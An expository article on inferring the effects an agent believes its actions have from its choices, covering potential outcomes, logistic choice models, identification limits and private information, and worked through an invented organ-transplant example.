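# Inferring the Effects an Agent Believes Its Actions Have from the Choices It Makes

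## Potential outcomes and the agent who chooses between them

Inferring perceived effects from choices is a problem in statistics, economics and machine learning. An agent, such as a doctor, a judge, a firm or a computer program, decides whether to act in each of a series of cases. An observer has records of what the agent could see about each case, what it did, and usually how the case turned out. The observer tries to infer from these records how much good the agent expected from acting. That expectation may be wrong, and one reason to infer it is to find out where.

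We need an exact definition of "effect" before we can ask whether an agent has misjudged one. The usual definition comes from the Neyman-Rubin framework of potential outcomes. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, trace the framework to the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who introduced it in 1923 for randomised experiments, and to Donald Rubin, who extended it in 1974 to observational data, where no experimenter assigns the treatments.

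### Two outcomes for every case

Suppose the agent can act (A = 1) or not act (A = 0). Each case then has two potential outcomes, Y(1) if the agent acts and Y(0) if the agent does not. The effect of acting in that case is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). An effect is therefore relative to an alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, thought most discussions of causation neglect this point. A transplant, for example, has one effect on survival compared with waiting for a better organ and another compared with never having a transplant.

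Only one of the two outcomes happens, which Holland named the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. If a fourth grader spends a year on a new arithmetic programme, nobody can observe what that child would have scored after spending that year on the standard one. Flicking a light switch on and off shows its effect on a lamp only if we assume that the room is otherwise the same at both flicks. That assumption would be less believable if the lamp had been flickering on its own all evening. Such stability is rarely believable for patients or pupils, so researchers estimate an average effect over many people instead of the effect on one.

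The average that matters here is the one within a context. Write x for the recorded facts of a case at the moment of choice, such as how ill a patient is. The true effect in context x is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

which statisticians call the conditional average treatment effect.

For example, a clinician receives offers of donor organs for patients and accepts or declines each one. The context has two values, sicker and less sick, and the outcome is survival for one year. Among sicker patients, the proportion who would survive is 0.75 with the transplant and 0.60 without it, so the true effect is +0.15. Among less sick patients, the proportions are 0.88 and 0.90, so the true effect is −0.02. These numbers are invented.

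An average effect of +0.15 could mean that transplants save 15 of every hundred sicker patients and harm none, or that they save 30 and kill 15. An observer could not tell which is true even from a perfect randomised trial because, as Wang and colleagues note, the answer depends on how the two potential outcomes are paired within each person, and no one can observe both in the same person.

### When records give the true effect

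To estimate τ(x) from records, an observer must know something about how actions were assigned to cases. Rubin (2005), in *Causal inference using potential outcomes*, calls this the assignment mechanism. When an agent chooses the actions, the mechanism is the agent's policy, π(x) = P(A = 1 | X = x), the probability that it acts in context x. Statisticians call this probability the propensity score.

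A policy can make a raw comparison badly misleading. Suppose half the patients at another, hypothetical transplant centre are sicker, and the survival figures above apply. The centre accepts 80 per cent of offers for sicker patients and 20 per cent of offers for the less sick. Then 77.6 per cent of the patients with transplants survive the year, against 84 per cent of those without. Someone comparing the two groups would conclude that transplants cause about six extra deaths per hundred patients. The true average effect over all patients is +0.065, which is almost the same size as the raw difference but has the opposite sign.

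The error arises because the two groups of patients had different chances of surviving without a transplant. Patients who received transplants would have survived at a rate of 0.66 without them, and the transplants raised that rate by 0.116 on average. Patients whose offers the centre declined survived at a rate of 0.84. The difference of 0.18 in survival without a transplant more than cancels the gain. De Lara (2023), in *A clarification on the links between potential outcomes and do-interventions*, describes the same pattern in general terms, noting that when weaker patients are more likely to take a medicine, recovery can be less common among those who take it even though the medicine helps. Health is then a confounder, a variable associated with both the treatment and the outcome.

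Comparing like with like removes the error. Within the sicker group the difference in survival is 0.75 − 0.60, which is right, and within the less sick group it is 0.88 − 0.90, which is right too. In symbols,

τ(x) = E[Y | A = 1, X = x] − E[Y | A = 0, X = x].

The right-hand side contains only things an observer can count. The equation holds under four conditions, and each can fail in the organ example.

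- **Consistency.** The recorded outcome of a case in which the agent took action a is Y(a). This presumes that the action is one definite thing. "Accepting an organ" is not quite that if some organs are much better than others and the records leave out their quality.
- **No interference between cases.** What the agent does in one case leaves the outcomes of other cases alone. Vaccination is the standard counterexample, since one person's vaccine protects the neighbours. Organs are another, because an organ that one patient declines may go to somebody else. The invented numbers ignore this.
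- **No unmeasured confounding.** Among cases with the same x, the action is independent of the potential outcomes. If the clinician notices frailty that nobody writes down, and declines offers for frail patients, the condition fails. De Lara points out that no one can test it, since a test would require both potential outcomes of the same case.
- **Overlap.** Both actions sometimes occur in every context, so that 0 < π(x) < 1. If a centre never declined an offer for a sicker patient, its records would contain no sicker patients without transplants, and nothing in them would supply the missing 0.60.

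Unlike ordinary records, a randomised trial guarantees the last two, because a coin flip doesn't depend on the patient's frailty and can put any patient in either group.

### The policy as evidence

An agent's choices mostly make true effects harder to estimate. Imbens (2019), in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, explains that economists worry about hidden confounders because they typically model people who optimise, often know more than the researcher, and take the expected results of their actions into account. Such people treat the cases in which they think treatment will help, so treatment is not random. Researchers usually adjust for the agent's policy and then ignore it, and the field calls the propensity score a "nuisance parameter".

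*Inverse Online Learning* (Chan, Curth and van der Schaar, 2022) uses the same three columns of data (context, action, outcome) to estimate the effects the agent believes its actions have. The agent's policy, which the usual analysis adjusts for, becomes the main evidence. If a clinician accepts organs more readily for less sick patients, and wants patients to live, then presumably the clinician expects a transplant to do more for those patients. To learn whether it really does, the observer still needs outcomes and the four conditions above.

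The aim also differs from that of two related machine learning methods. Imitation learning fits a policy that reproduces the agent's choices, and it can succeed without explaining why the agent made them. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that the agent seems to be maximising. One version, by Ioana Bica and colleagues, describes that reward in terms of potential outcomes, but Chan and colleagues object that it estimates the true effects and then assumes the agent perceives them correctly. An observer who makes that assumption cannot detect the agent's mistaken beliefs about those effects, and has to attribute every odd choice to unusual preferences.

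### The Roy model

Economists have modeled choice as a comparison of outcomes since 1951, when A. D. Roy wrote about workers who could either hunt or fish. Each worker's skills determine two potential earnings, one for each occupation, and the worker chooses the occupation that pays more. These earnings correspond to Y(1) and Y(0), and the worker acts as the assignment mechanism, although the economists who developed the model worked independently of Neyman and Rubin.

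Roy wanted to know how this self-selection affects the distribution of earnings. Honore and Heckman (1990), in *The Empirical Content of the Roy Model*, showed that in his original version, where the logarithms of skills follow a normal distribution, earnings are less unequal than they would be if someone assigned workers to occupations at random. Self-selection also distorts what an observer sees in each occupation. Heckman (2023), in *Notes on Roy Models and Generalized Roy Model*, works through a case in which the two skills are strongly correlated, but skill in the first occupation varies much more than skill in the second. People with a talent for the second occupation are then usually even better at the first and choose it instead, so those who stay in the second are below average at it.

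Workers in Roy's model know what they would earn in either occupation. In the generalised model that Heckman sets out, the agent has only some information I and picks the option j with the largest E[Y_j − C_j | I], where C_j is the cost of taking option j. The agent may therefore regret the choice once the outcome is known. The cost term also makes it harder to infer beliefs from choices, because a worker who judges the pay correctly may still turn down the better-paid job.

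### The effect the agent perceives

An expectation written like Heckman's normally uses the true probabilities, given what the agent knows. Chan and colleagues drop that requirement. Their agent carries a perceived model of its environment, a set of beliefs about how outcomes arise, which need not match the real process. From the perceived model follow two perceived potential outcomes for each context, μ̃₁(x) if the agent acts and μ̃₀(x) if it does not. Their difference is the perceived effect:

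τ̃(x) = μ̃₁(x) − μ̃₀(x).

The agent chooses based on τ̃(x), the effect it believes its action has, and acts more readily when τ̃(x) is larger, but the outcomes depend on the actual effect, τ(x). The definition of τ̃(x) doesn't depend on how the agent formed its belief. A clinician may have reasoned carefully about causes or may have mistaken a correlation on the ward for an effect, and in either case τ̃(x) is the difference the clinician expects.

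An agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions need not converge to the true effects with experience. Chan and colleagues allow the perceived model to be misspecified, meaning that no version of it available to the agent is correct, and they consider this important because people generally have to simplify. For example, a clinician who assumes that a transplant has the same effect on every patient cannot believe that the effect is +0.15 for one group and −0.02 for another. If half the patients are sicker, even flawless evidence from a randomised trial would leave this clinician believing that the effect is +0.065 for everyone, which is too low for one group and too high for the other. The agent's own choices can also limit its evidence. Like the observer, it sees only the outcome of the action it took, so a clinician who has stopped accepting organs for some kind of patient will see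 no more transplants in such patients that might prove the decision wrong.

The clinician in the organ example believes that a transplant adds 0.05 to the survival of sicker patients and 0.10 to that of the less sick. With these beliefs, invented like the rest, the example is complete:

| Context | Survival with transplant | Survival without | True effect τ(x) | Perceived effect τ̃(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
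| Sicker | 0.75 | 0.60 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| Less sick | 0.88 | 0.90 | −0.02 | +0.10 |

The clinician underestimates the benefit by 0.10 for the sicker patients and overestimates it by 0.12 for the less sick, and wrongly believes that the less sick benefit more. How much harm these errors do depends on how the clinician turns beliefs into choices. A clinician who accepted whenever the perceived effect was above zero would accept every offer, and with equal numbers in the two groups, 81.5 per cent of patients would survive the year. Accepting only for the sicker patients would raise that to 82.5 per cent. The whole loss comes from the less sick patients, where the belief has the wrong sign. The error about the sicker patients is nearly as large but does no harm, because the clinician would accept whether the expected effect was +0.05 or +0.15.

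The standard in this comparison is τ(x), the best anyone could do with the information in x. Shahn and Stensrud (2026), in *Trust Me, I'm a Doctor?*, describe a more demanding standard, an ideal doctor who treats exactly those patients for whom Y(1) is greater than Y(0). No real doctor can do this reliably, so not every shortfall should count as a false belief. A clinician has not necessarily misperceived anything when a sicker patient dies after a transplant but would have lived without one. An agent misperceives the effect when τ̃(x) differs from τ(x), given the information the agent had.

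Shahn and Stensrud also offer a way to check whether doctors' choices follow true effects at all, without any model of belief. It needs the average outcome if everyone received treatment, V_T, and if no one did, V_C, both of which a trial can supply, along with the average outcome under doctors' actual decisions, V_U, and the share of patients they treat, p. Then

G = V_U − [p·V_T + (1 − p)·V_C].

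The bracket is what doctors would achieve by treating the same number of patients but choosing them on irrelevant grounds, like the doctor in Shahn and Stensrud's example who treats only redheads. At the imaginary centre that accepted mostly for sicker patients, V_U is 0.808 and the bracket is 0.7825, so G is about +0.026. If the two acceptance rates were swapped, as they might be for a clinician with the beliefs in the table, G would be about −0.026. Shahn and Stensrud caution that a negative G does not prove that every doctor is ignoring useful information, because G pools many doctors' decisions. G also doesn't measure how large an agent believes the effects are. Choices that run against the true effects suggest that somebody has ranked the effects in the wrong order, but inferring figures such as +0.05 and +0.10 from acceptance rates requires an explicit rule connecting what an agent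 believes with how often it acts.

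## How a choice is turned into a perceived effect

An observer who sees only choices has to assume something about how the agent gets from a belief to an action. Chan and colleagues call their assumption perceived optimality and state it in two versions. In the first, the agent always makes the same choice in a given context. It picks the option it thinks has the better outcome, so it acts exactly when the perceived effect τ̃(x) is above zero. In the second, the agent sometimes acts and sometimes doesn't in the same context, and the probability that it acts rises with τ̃(x). An observer who assumes more about how that probability rises can infer more.

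### An agent that never wavers

If the clinician in the organ example always chooses the action they believe is better, they accept every offer, because both perceived effects (+0.05 for sicker patients and +0.10 for the less sick) are positive. The observer can infer only the signs of these effects, because a clinician who believed the effects were +0.001 and +0.60 would leave the same records. The records would also lack overlap, since they would contain no declined offers, so the observer could not estimate the true effects either.

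Richer contexts let the observer infer somewhat more. Suppose the records grade sickness from 0 to 40, and the clinician accepts every offer for patients graded below 25 and none for patients graded above that. The observer then knows that the perceived effect crosses zero at about 25, but not how steeply it falls on either side.

### Ranking contexts by how often the agent acts

Now suppose the clinician wavers, accepting 50 per cent of offers for sicker patients and 73 per cent for the less sick. If the probability of accepting rises with the benefit the clinician expects, and the same function relates the two in both groups, then the clinician must expect more benefit for the less sick. The observer can infer this without knowing the function. An observer who had also estimated the true effects would know that the clinician has the order wrong, because sicker patients actually benefit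 more.

The ranking depends on the function being the same in both groups. A clinician might accept more often than not whenever the perceived effect is positive, but have judgement that fluctuates much more for sicker patients. The clinician might then believe the effect is +0.15 for sicker patients and accept 68 per cent of the time, but believe it is +0.05 for less sick patients and accept 73 per cent of the time. The acceptance rates would rank the groups in the wrong order. The ranking can also be wrong if the threshold for acting differs between the groups.

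An agent that accepts most offers may still not expect a benefit from them on average. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) shows that an observer who assumes nothing about the noise in choices can learn nothing about the preferences behind them. The same argument applies to perceived effects. Suppose a clinician's estimate for one kind of patient is +0.05 on 60 per cent of days and −0.125 on the other 40 per cent. The clinician accepts 60 per cent of offers, yet the average estimate is −0.02. If the noise were symmetric around the average, accepting more than half the time would show that the average estimate is positive. If the noise also had the same distribution in every context, acceptance rates would show how the average estimates rank across contexts. An observer cannot check either condition from choices alone, because nobody observes the fluctuating estimates.

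Decision times can partly replace these assumptions. People tend to decide faster when one option seems much better than the other. In the example above, the clinician refuses on days when the difference looks large, so refusals should be quicker than acceptances, which would give the observer a sign that the noise is lopsided. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues turn this into a test. Let p be the share of acceptances, with p above one half. The average perceived effect cannot be negative, whatever the shape of the noise, if at every time t the fraction of refusals made by t is at most p/(1 − p) times the fraction of acceptances made by t. The test needs records of how long each decision took, which are easy to collect in a laboratory but harder to find for decisions made years ago.

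### The logistic rule

To get numbers, the observer has to specify the function. Chan and colleagues use the logistic rule:

π(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(τ̃(x) − β))).

The threshold β is the perceived effect at which the agent acts half the time. An agent that cared only about the outcome would have a threshold of zero. A clinician with β = 0.05 is more likely to accept than decline only when the perceived gain exceeds about five percentage points, perhaps because surgery is costly or unpleasant.

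The other parameter, α, sets how closely choices follow beliefs. With α = 20, the acceptance rate is 73 per cent when the perceived effect is 0.05 above the threshold and 88 per cent when it is 0.10 above. For a perceived effect 0.05 above the threshold, the rate rises to 99 per cent with α = 100 and falls to 52 per cent, close to chance, with α = 2. As α grows without limit, the clinician always accepts when the perceived effect is above the threshold and never accepts when it is below.

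To invert the rule, take the logarithm of the odds, logit(π) = log(π/(1 − π)). This equals α(τ̃ − β), so

τ̃(x) = β + logit(π(x)) / α.

Let α = 20 and β = 0.05. The acceptance rate for sicker patients is 50 per cent, whose logit is 0, so the perceived effect is 0.05. For less sick patients the rate is 73 per cent, whose logit is 1, so the perceived effect is 0.05 + 1/20 = 0.10. Both values match the beliefs the example started with.

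The inversion is most precise for agents that often waver between accepting and refusing. If the observer knows α and β and has 100 offers in a group, the estimate of the perceived effect has a standard error of about 0.01 when the acceptance rate is near 50 per cent. Near 99 per cent, the standard error is about 0.05, because one more or one fewer refusal greatly changes the estimated odds. If the clinician accepted all 100 offers, the estimate would be infinite.

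The logistic rule comes from economists' random-utility models of discrete choice, in which each option's value is a fixed part plus random noise and the agent picks the option with the highest total. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927 with normally distributed noise, which gives the probit model. R. Duncan Luce derived the logistic form in 1959 from an axiom about choice probabilities, without mentioning noise. Random-utility models produce the same form if the noise on each option is independent and follows a Gumbel distribution, because the difference between two such terms has a logistic distribution.

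McFadden also points out that a single person whose values fluctuate is formally equivalent to a population of people with different but fixed values. In the organ example, an acceptance rate of 73 per cent could therefore come from one clinician whose values fluctuate, or from a hundred clinicians of whom 73 always accept and 27 never do. In the second case, the inferred τ̃ describes the middle of a range of opinions, and perhaps no individual clinician holds that middle opinion.

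Researchers now fit the same kind of model to artificial agents. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 described outcomes, swapped the order of the options, and fitted Thurstone's model to the resulting frequencies. They inferred the models' preferences among outcomes rather than their beliefs about effects, but they worked backwards from choices in the same way. They also checked for cycles. An agent that picks A over B, B over C and C over A has no consistent set of values for an observer to recover, and such cycles had a probability below 1 per cent in the largest models.

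The inferred size of a perceived effect depends on whether the researcher uses the logistic curve or the normal one. Suppose an agent acts 50 per cent of the time in one context, 73 per cent in another and 99 per cent in a third. Under the logistic rule, the gap in perceived effect between the first and third contexts is 4.6 times the gap between the first and second. Under the normal rule, it is 3.8 times. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, therefore treats the choice of curve as a substantive assumption that the researcher has to defend.

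### Different beliefs, the same choices

So far the observer has simply known α and β. Without that knowledge, the same acceptance rates fit very different clinicians:

| α | β | Perceived effect, sicker | Perceived effect, less sick | Acceptance, sicker | Acceptance, less sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | +0.05 | +0.10 | 50% | 73% |
| 10 | 0.10 | +0.10 | +0.20 | 50% | 73% |
| 20 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.05 | 50% | 73% |

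The clinician in the middle row expects twice as much benefit as the one in the top row, but also demands twice as much, and their choices are half as sensitive to the benefit they expect. The clinician in the bottom row thinks transplants harm both groups, but is so keen to operate that they still accept half the time when they expect a loss of ten percentage points. The three clinicians could not be told apart by their acceptances, however much data we had.

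The clinicians make very different errors. For the less sick patients, whose true effect is −0.02, the clinician in the top row overestimates the effect by 0.12, the one in the middle row overestimates it by 0.22, and the one in the bottom row underestimates it by 0.03. An observer who picked the wrong row could warn a clinician against optimism when the clinician was in fact slightly pessimistic.

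The table shows two operations that leave every choice probability unchanged. The first multiplies all the perceived effects and β by the same positive number and divides α by that number, which changes the scale of the effects. The second adds the same number to all the perceived effects and to β, which moves the zero point and can change an effect's sign.

The logistic rule identifies the order of the contexts by perceived effect and the relative size of the gaps between them. If a third group of patients had an acceptance rate of 88 per cent, the step in perceived effect from the 73 per cent group to the 88 per cent group would equal the step from the 50 per cent group to the 73 per cent group in all three rows. The observer can also tell that the perceived effect exceeds the agent's threshold wherever the agent acts more than half the time.

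Statisticians usually fix the missing scale and zero at convenient values, which they call normalisation. A standard logistic regression effectively sets α = 1 and β = 0. In the organ example, this gives perceived effects of 0 and 1. The 1 means only that the less sick are one unit of log odds ahead, although taken literally it would mean that the clinician thinks every less sick patient would die without a transplant and live with one.

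Normalising is harmless as long as nobody mistakes the convention for a finding. Gao's rule is that a quantity can be identified only if it stays the same under every operation that leaves the model unchanged. Choice probabilities meet this condition, and so do ratios of the weights that the agent gives to different features of a case. Levels and percentage changes do not. Gao compares them to temperature: a rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000 per cent in Celsius, 53 per cent in Fahrenheit and 3.6 per cent in Kelvin. Similarly, the claim "The clinician thinks transplants help the less sick twice as much" is true in the top two rows of the table but makes no sense in the bottom row.

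### Differences between outcomes, and their levels

Even an observer who knew α and β exactly would learn only the difference between the two perceived outcomes from the choices. Suppose one clinician expects sicker patients to survive at a rate of 0.65 with a transplant and 0.60 without one, while another expects 0.25 and 0.20. They make the same choices because both think a transplant adds 0.05 to the survival rate.

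An observer can't tell from acceptance rates alone which evidence would correct a clinician's error. For sicker patients, the true survival rates are 0.75 with a transplant and 0.60 without one. A clinician who believes the effect is +0.05 may be too pessimistic about transplants, expecting 0.65 and 0.60, or too optimistic about waiting, expecting 0.75 and 0.70. In the first case, it would help to show the clinician how well transplanted patients do. In the second, the clinician already knows that and needs to see how many patients die without a transplant.

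Chan and colleagues model each perceived outcome as a weighted sum of the features of the case, with one set of weights, ω₁, for acting and another, ω₀, for not acting. They set ω₀ to zero, which doesn't affect the predicted choices because those depend only on the difference between the two sets. ω₁ then gives the weights of the perceived effect itself. The perceived outcome of not acting becomes zero in every context, but this zero doesn't represent the clinician's opinion. A negative weight on sickness in ω₁ could therefore mean that the clinician thinks sicker patients do worse than others after a transplant, or that they do better than others without one.

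Setting ω₀ to zero fixes the level but leaves the scale free. Chan and colleagues estimate α and β from the same choices as the weights, and doubling the weights and β while halving α would fit those choices equally well. The relative sizes of the weights would stay the same, so a statement that sickness counts for twice as much as age could be sound, provided the units for each are clear. The zero point is less secure, because a weighted sum that includes a constant can absorb any change in β. Leaving the constant out fixes the zero point, but only by assuming that the agent expects no effect when every recorded feature equals zero. That case depends on how the features were coded, so recording a patient's temperature in Fahrenheit instead of Celsius would change it.

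### Varying a known stake until the agent switches

An observer who can alter the choice can recover the scale by attaching something of known value to one of the options and varying that value until the agent switches options.

Suppose the transplant centre can give a supportive treatment to any patient whose organ offer it declines. Trials have shown that the treatment adds s to one-year survival, and the clinician accepts that figure. The perceived advantage of the transplant then falls from τ̃ to τ̃ − s. A clinician who chooses consistently and has a threshold of zero would accept offers for sicker patients as long as s was below 0.05, and for less sick patients as long as it was below 0.10. These values of s, at which the clinician switches from accepting to declining, are the perceived effects of the transplant on one-year survival.

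If the clinician does waver, the acceptance rate falls gradually as s rises:

logit(π) = α(τ̃ − β) − αs.

The slope of this line gives α. Raising s from 0 to 0.05 would lower acceptance for sicker patients from 50 to 27 per cent if α were 20, but only to 38 per cent if α were 10, so the observer could distinguish the top two rows of the table. Economists have long used this approach in surveys that ask what people would pay for things without a market price. *Efficient estimation methods for closed-ended contingent valuation surveys* applies it to recreational fishermen. Respondents accept or reject a stated sum, either as a fee for using a resource or as payment for giving it up. Because the sum varies between respondents, the method can estimate the spread of the noise separately from the weights of the factors that affect willingness to pay.

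The observer still cannot locate the zero point of τ̃. The clinician accepts half the time when s = τ̃ − β, and in both the top and bottom rows this difference is 0 for the sicker patients and 0.05 for the less sick. A clinician who expects a small benefit and requires one switches at the same point as a clinician who expects harm and tolerates it. To recover τ̃, the observer must know β or arrange a choice in which β is zero.

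Experimental economists can arrange such a choice because they design the bets. *Explaining the BDM—or Any Random Binary Choice Elicitation Mechanism—to Subjects* (Healy, 2020) describes a list of a hundred questions for measuring how likely a person thinks some event is. In each question the person chooses between $20 if the event occurs and a stated chance of $20, which rises from 1 per cent in the first question to 100 per cent in the last. A person who thinks the event has a probability of about 30 per cent will choose the bet on the event at first and switch to the stated chance near question 30. Both options offer the same prize, so it doesn't matter how much the person wants $20. The experimenter picks one question at random and pays out on it, so lying about the switching point can only lead to a worse option on some question. A person who never prefers a dominated gamble will therefore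 answer truthfully. The main alternative is to use scoring rules, which pay people according to the accuracy of their forecasts. The abstract of *Belief Elicitation Using Binary-Choice Lists* reports that, under broad conditions, such lists need assumptions no stronger than those of scoring rules.

An observer could even recover the levels with two such lists. On one, the clinician would bet on whether a sicker patient who receives a transplant survives the year, and on the other, whether a sicker patient who does not receive one survives the year. The switching points would be μ̃₁(x) on the first list and μ̃₀(x) on the second. The bets would have to concern different patients, because Healy's method requires an event that the experimenter can verify, and nobody can verify both potential outcomes for one patient.

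People do not always answer these lists as the theory predicts. Healy reports an experiment with Alexander Brown in which subjects failed to report truthfully when they saw the whole list on one screen, but reported truthfully when each question appeared on its own screen and in random order. Choices are also noisy. When Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee measured the value people put on money in 1951, their subjects did not switch cleanly from refusing a bet to taking it. Mosteller and Nogee treated subjects as indifferent to a bet they took about half the time.

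Medical researchers use switching points to measure how much risk patients will accept. For *Different diseases, different needs*, Corazolla, Eskes and colleagues (2024) collected 85 surveys from patients with rare metabolic diseases and parents of patients. Respondents chose between their current care and a gene therapy whose stated risks varied. Someone who accepted the therapy at a 5 per cent risk of severe side effects but refused it at 10 per cent had a risk tolerance between those two figures. The result is an interval because each respondent made only three choices per type of risk. The survey told respondents what the risks were, so the switching point measured how they weighed risks against benefits. To measure a belief, the observer has to hold that trade-off fixed and leave the agent to judge the effect. This is easier with an artificial agent, which can face the same choice repeatedly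 with only the stake changed.

### More than two actions

A clinician may be able to accept an organ, decline it, or ask for more tests first. The usual extension of the logistic rule is the softmax, which Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, use in another study of organ allocation. The probability of each action is proportional to exp(α·μ̃ₐ(x)), where μ̃ₐ(x) is the outcome the agent expects from action a. For any two actions a and b,

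μ̃ₐ(x) − μ̃_b(x) = log(π(a | x) / π(b | x)) / α.

Adding a constant to every perceived outcome still doesn't change the agent's choices, so the observer picks one action as a baseline and measures the others against it. This version of the rule has no β. If an agent likes or dislikes an action for reasons unrelated to its outcome, the rule needs a separate threshold for that action, which is one more quantity that someone has to set from outside.

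The softmax also makes the odds between two actions independent of the other options available, which can badly mislead an observer. McFadden gives the example of people who choose a bicycle and a pony equally often. If a second bicycle of a different colour becomes available, about half of them should still choose the pony, and the rest should split between the bicycles. The odds of the pony against the first bicycle then rise from 1:1 to 2:1. An observer who applied the formula above would conclude that the pony had gained log(2)/α in value, although people valued it no more than before. The same would happen with a clinician who could choose between two nearly identical surgical techniques.

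One remedy is to group similar actions into nests and let the noise have a different scale in each. According to *Nested logit* (2026), the choices determine only the products of scales and weights, so the observer must still fix exactly one scale, however many levels of grouping there are. The pony is alone in its nest, so its scale cancels out of the probabilities.

An observer who doesn't trust any of these formulas can fall back on a weaker condition, the counterpart for many actions of the rule that acting becomes more likely as the perceived effect rises. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, use it under the name of cyclic monotonicity and show that it holds for a broad class of nearly rational agents, including all those that random-utility models describe. For two contexts x and x′ it requires that

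Σₐ [π(a | x) − π(a | x′)] · [μ̃ₐ(x) − μ̃ₐ(x′)] ≥ 0.

From one context to another, the agent's choices must shift on the whole towards the actions whose perceived outcomes have improved most. With two actions, this reduces to ranking contexts by acceptance rate. With three or more, the rate of a single action is not a reliable measure of how the agent perceives it, because the agent may choose an action less often even when its perceived outcome has improved, if that of another action has improved more.

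## What follows if the agent knows something the observer does not

The calculations so far have assumed that the observer and the agent work from the same facts. Chan and colleagues call this assumption mutual observability. It requires the recorded context to contain "only and all the information available to the agent" when it chooses, so the records must include everything the agent used and nothing it could not see.

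Chan and colleagues describe the assumption as generally unverifiable. To check that the records are complete, an observer would need a list of everything the agent knew, which usually doesn't exist. Suppose a clinician accepts one offer and declines another that looks identical in the records. The clinician may have chosen inconsistently, or may have noticed a difference that nobody wrote down. Chan and colleagues keep the assumption because they see little chance of learning anything meaningful without it. If the agent could be responding to any unrecorded fact, almost any beliefs could explain almost any choices.

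Mutual observability is a stronger assumption than no unmeasured confounding, which observers need to estimate true effects. Suppose a clinician declines transplant offers whenever the operating theatre is busy, and a busy theatre does not affect how patients fare. An observer who does not know when the theatre is busy can still estimate the true effects correctly. But acceptance rates now depend partly on the theatre's timetable, and the observer would mistake the refusals it causes for doubt about transplants.

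### Good and poor organs

A hidden fact distorts the inference more if it also affects the outcome. In the organ example, the sicker patients survive the year at a rate of 0.75 with a transplant and 0.60 without one. Suppose half the organs offered to them are good, with a survival rate of 0.95, and half are poor, with a rate of 0.55, so the average is still 0.75. Only the clinician can tell good organs from poor ones, and the clinician knows both survival rates.

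This clinician accepts the good organs, which add 0.35 to survival, and declines the poor ones, which would reduce it by 0.05. The acceptance rate is therefore 50 per cent. With a threshold of zero, an observer using the logistic rule infers from that rate a perceived effect of zero, whatever the value of α. Any other choice rule that treats gains and losses symmetrically gives the same result. Patients whose offers the clinician accepted survived at a rate of 0.95 and the others at 0.60, so the observer estimates a true effect of +0.35.

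| | Good organ | Poor organ | Average | Observer's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect the clinician expects | +0.35 | −0.05 | +0.15 | 0 |
| True effect | +0.35 | −0.05 | +0.15 | +0.35 |

The observer would report that the clinician underestimates the benefit of a transplant by 0.35, even though the clinician has made no error. Because the records omit organ quality, the estimate of the perceived effect is 0.15 too low and the estimate of the true effect is 0.20 too high. Anyone who trusted the report would urge the clinician to accept more offers, all of which would be for poor organs.

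The acceptance rate here measures how often the hidden fact favours a transplant, not how much benefit the clinician expects. If the survival rate with poor organs were only 0.10, the clinician would still accept half the offers and the observer would still report 0 and +0.35, but the average effect would be −0.075.

Wavering reduces the error but doesn't remove it. With α = 20 and a threshold of zero, the clinician would accept nearly all the good organs and 27 per cent of the poor ones, or 63 per cent of all organs. The observer would then infer a perceived effect of about +0.03 and a true effect of about +0.27.

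Some private information barely distorts the observer's estimates. Suppose the survival rates were 0.80 with a good organ and 0.70 with a poor one. A consistent clinician would accept both, so knowing the organ's quality would not affect the choices. Even with a wavering clinician (α = 20), the observer would infer a perceived effect of +0.13 and a true effect of +0.15, when both are really +0.15.

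Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that what an expert knows beyond a model has value for a decision only if it can move belief across the point where the best action changes. They compared five radiologists with an image classifier on 500 chest X-rays and looked at the tenth of cases where reader and classifier disagreed most. When both kinds of error were weighted equally, the reader's opinion left the best action unchanged in 11 per cent of those cases on average. When a false alarm was weighted five times as heavily as a missed finding, the best action stayed the same in 97 per cent. Hidden facts therefore pose the greatest risk to an observer when they are large enough to reverse a choice.

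### What organ records leave out

In liver transplantation, the surgeon may know something the observer does not about how much fat the donor liver contains, and very fatty livers tend to do worse. According to *Higher thresholds for the utilization of steatotic allografts in liver transplantation*, the US registry recorded liver fat for only 16,306 of 41,347 transplants between 2006 and mid-2015. Surgeons can often see the fat anyway. *Multi-compartment profiling of donor-derived microRNAs during liver graft procurement* describes three livers that surgeons declined because they looked fatty during the operation. Laboratory examination later put the fat at 30, 45 and 60 per cent.

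The surgeons were right about those three, but *A Novel Digital Algorithm for Identifying Liver Steatosis Using Smartphone-Captured Images* warns that judging a liver by its colour and contour can be unreliable. The observer therefore lacks the surgeon's impression of the liver, and a laboratory figure is only a rough substitute for it. It may also be unclear whose impression matters. In Britain, according to *Normothermic Machine Perfusion*, the surgeon who retrieves a liver after hours judges it by sight and touch, while the surgeon who will implant it has only photographs.

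Records sometimes contain evidence of an agent's private information. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) describes how US kidney records preserve the order of offers, the responses and the stated reasons for refusal. The order matters because an organ offered to the tenth patient on the list has usually been refused several times already. *Social Learning in Lung Transplant Decision* (2024) reports that, among patients who at first showed interest in a lung, those further down the list are less likely to finally accept it, even after adjustment for donor and patient risks. An observer who left list position out of the context would misread those refusals.

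### A test for private information

An observer can sometimes show that the records are incomplete, though nobody can confirm that they are complete. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) studied 3,617 patients who came to hospital with acute gastrointestinal bleeding. They paired patients who were identical on the nine features in a standard risk score. If the doctors knew nothing relevant beyond those features, only chance would determine which patient in a pair they admitted.

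Among 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on the nine features, there were 44 in which the doctors admitted one patient and discharged the other, and only one of the two went on to have a bad outcome, such as death or an urgent procedure. In 42 of the 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who went on to have the bad outcome, so they clearly knew something that the features left out.

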